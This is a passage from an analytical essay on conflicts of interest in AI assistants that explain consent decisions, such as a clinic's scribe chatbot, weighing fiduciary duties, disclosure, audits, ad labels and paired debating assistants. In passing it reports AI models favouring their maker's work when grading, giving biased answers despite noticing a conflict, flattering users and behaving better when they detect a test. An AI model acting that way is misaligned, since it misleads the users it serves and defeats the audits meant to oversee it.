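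Commercial incentives can make this worse. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies design conversational assistants to keep people talking, and that users may be less satisfied in the short term when an assistant corrects them or admits uncertainty. A company that measures success by conversation length would have little reason to offer a patient two sentences about data storage and a button for refusing, even if that might serve her best.

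### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors also know more than the people they advise and could profit at their expense, so the law imposes fiduciary duties on them. Erickson proposes holding the companies behind conversational assistants to a similar standard. When a conflict of interest arises, the assistant would have to disclose it or refuse to answer, unless the company removed the conflict.

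Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers can owe users duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Developers can breach these duties without causing harm. This makes the duties well suited to consent, because a patient who agreed to a recording after a biased explanation has been wronged even if the recording never leaks.

On this account, a developer takes on fiduciary duties by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, and by inviting her to rely on it. The case is stronger when the advice is more sensitive, the user discloses more and she uses the assistant for longer. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months would probably qualify, but a clinic's chatbot used for ten minutes might not. The clinic's doctors already owe their patients fiduciary duties, which might cover the chatbot too. The job applicant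 in Chicago has a weaker case, because Lange notes that even an employer's power over its employees doesn't make the relationship fiduciary, and the applicant isn't even an employee yet.

Erickson would place the duty of loyalty on the companies that design and deploy the assistant, in reply to critics who say that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. A more serious problem is that company officers already have a fiduciary duty to their company, which may earn more by serving advertisers or deployers than users. Lange acknowledges that the related proposal to treat online services as "information fiduciaries" is still debated. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices operate under such duties. But a law firm's client usually pays for its advice, whereas the patient pays nothing for the clinic's chatbot. The duty would require some companies to change how they make money, which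 is equally a reason for and against it.

A loyal assistant could also become overbearing. If it must act in the patient's best interests, it might steer her into refusing a scribe she would have been happy to accept. Erickson wants assistants to warn people about risks but still give them the information and leave the decision to them. For consent, the duty would have to require the assistant to help the patient decide by her own standards, whatever its developer thinks is good for her.

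The hardest part is checking whether a company keeps to the duty. A patient can't show that her chatbot was biased when the bias appears only across thousands of answers, but an auditor could by asking about the same scribe many times and changing only the maker's name. Regulators could require this test before a clinic uses the chatbot and again after every major update. The auditor should be careful about using AI to grade the answers, because Betley and colleagues found that coding assistants sometimes gave higher marks to text labelled as the work of their own company's model. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, so the auditor should check real conversations too, with patients' permission.

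### Telling people about conflicts

Disclosure is less demanding than a full duty of loyalty. Erickson suggests that an assistant mention a conflict of interest whenever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised, perhaps at the top of its message. The clinic's chatbot could begin by telling the patient that the clinic pays for it and would like her to agree.

She still wouldn't know what it had left out. In one test by Betley and colleagues, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. When the company was Anthropic, Claude models' reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest, but the models still gave lower probabilities than they did for other companies. A warning may also make people distrust accurate statements. This may have happened in the persuasion experiments when users read a chatbot's instructions.

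A disclosure can also fail to reach the user. Pouryousef and colleagues studied ads that outside services return to AI agents, for example when an agent searches for a product. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit label such as "sponsored", and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for. Any label goes to the model, and the user sees it only if the model passes it on. The problem is still small, since only 0.57% of the open servers they examined showed any evidence of ads.

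They propose a standard label that the user's app displays regardless of what the model writes. A consent chatbot could likewise display a fixed notice of who pays for it and who built its model. The notice wouldn't correct a biased answer, but the patient would know when to look for a second opinion.

### Choosing one's own assistant

For that second opinion, the patient could give the clinic's notice to an assistant she has chosen. The clinic would no longer control the assistant's instructions, but the developer's interests would remain. Flattery might also get worse, because an assistant she has used for months has more information about what she likes to hear.

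Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers working on political subjects to use AI from more than one company, or to use no AI at all. A patient could likewise ask about an AI scribe using a model from a company with no stake in it, in a new conversation without her usual profile. Few patients will know which company supplies the scribe's model, so the clinic would have to tell them.

Cost is the main objection to leaving this to patients. Those who can't afford a subscription may have to use a version with ads, which Wu and colleagues expect to serve them less well. The people least able to refuse a job interview or a specialist's terms would then also get the worst advice. Governments could pay for independent assistants, as many do for legal aid. They could also charge deployers a fee for each consent request and have a separate body choose the assistant, so that the employer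 in Chicago would pay for the applicant's assistant without choosing it.

That body might have its own interests. For example, a health ministry that hopes scribes will save money might prefer an assistant that patients rarely disagree with. Publishing the test questions and answers would let patient groups repeat the checks, but developers could train their models to pass those questions. Keeping some questions secret until after each test would make such training harder.

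### An assistant for each side

A patient could also have two assistants, one explaining why she might accept the scribe and the other why she might not. Debate has helped lay judges in some experiments, though not by enough to make their verdicts reliable. This arrangement doesn't require either assistant to be neutral, which helps because neutrality is hard to verify.

The arrangement fails if the clinic supplies both sides and chooses a weak critic. Two assistants built on the same model may also leave out the same facts. Suppose the clinic's assistant fails to mention the year of storage in 60% of conversations, and the critic fails to mention it in 20%. If the omissions are independent, both leave it out in

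$$0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$$

or 12% of conversations. If the critic's omissions all occur in conversations where the clinic's assistant is silent too, the figure is 20%. Using models from different companies should help, provided they didn't learn the same habits from similar training data.

A critic that must oppose every scribe may also frighten patients away from good ones. Letting it concede that a scribe is good would help, as long as nobody rewards it for how many patients refuse. Its funder could instead pay for important facts that the clinic's explanation left out, with an independent reviewer deciding which facts are important.

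Giving every patient a live debate would be expensive, and many wouldn't read it. A patients' organisation could instead use a critic once for each scribe, have an expert check its objections, and publish the best ones for clinics to show beside their own explanations. Patients with unusual worries could still ask either assistant questions.

The critic would also need evidence. In a clinic, it could ask for the storage contract and a sample of corrected notes.
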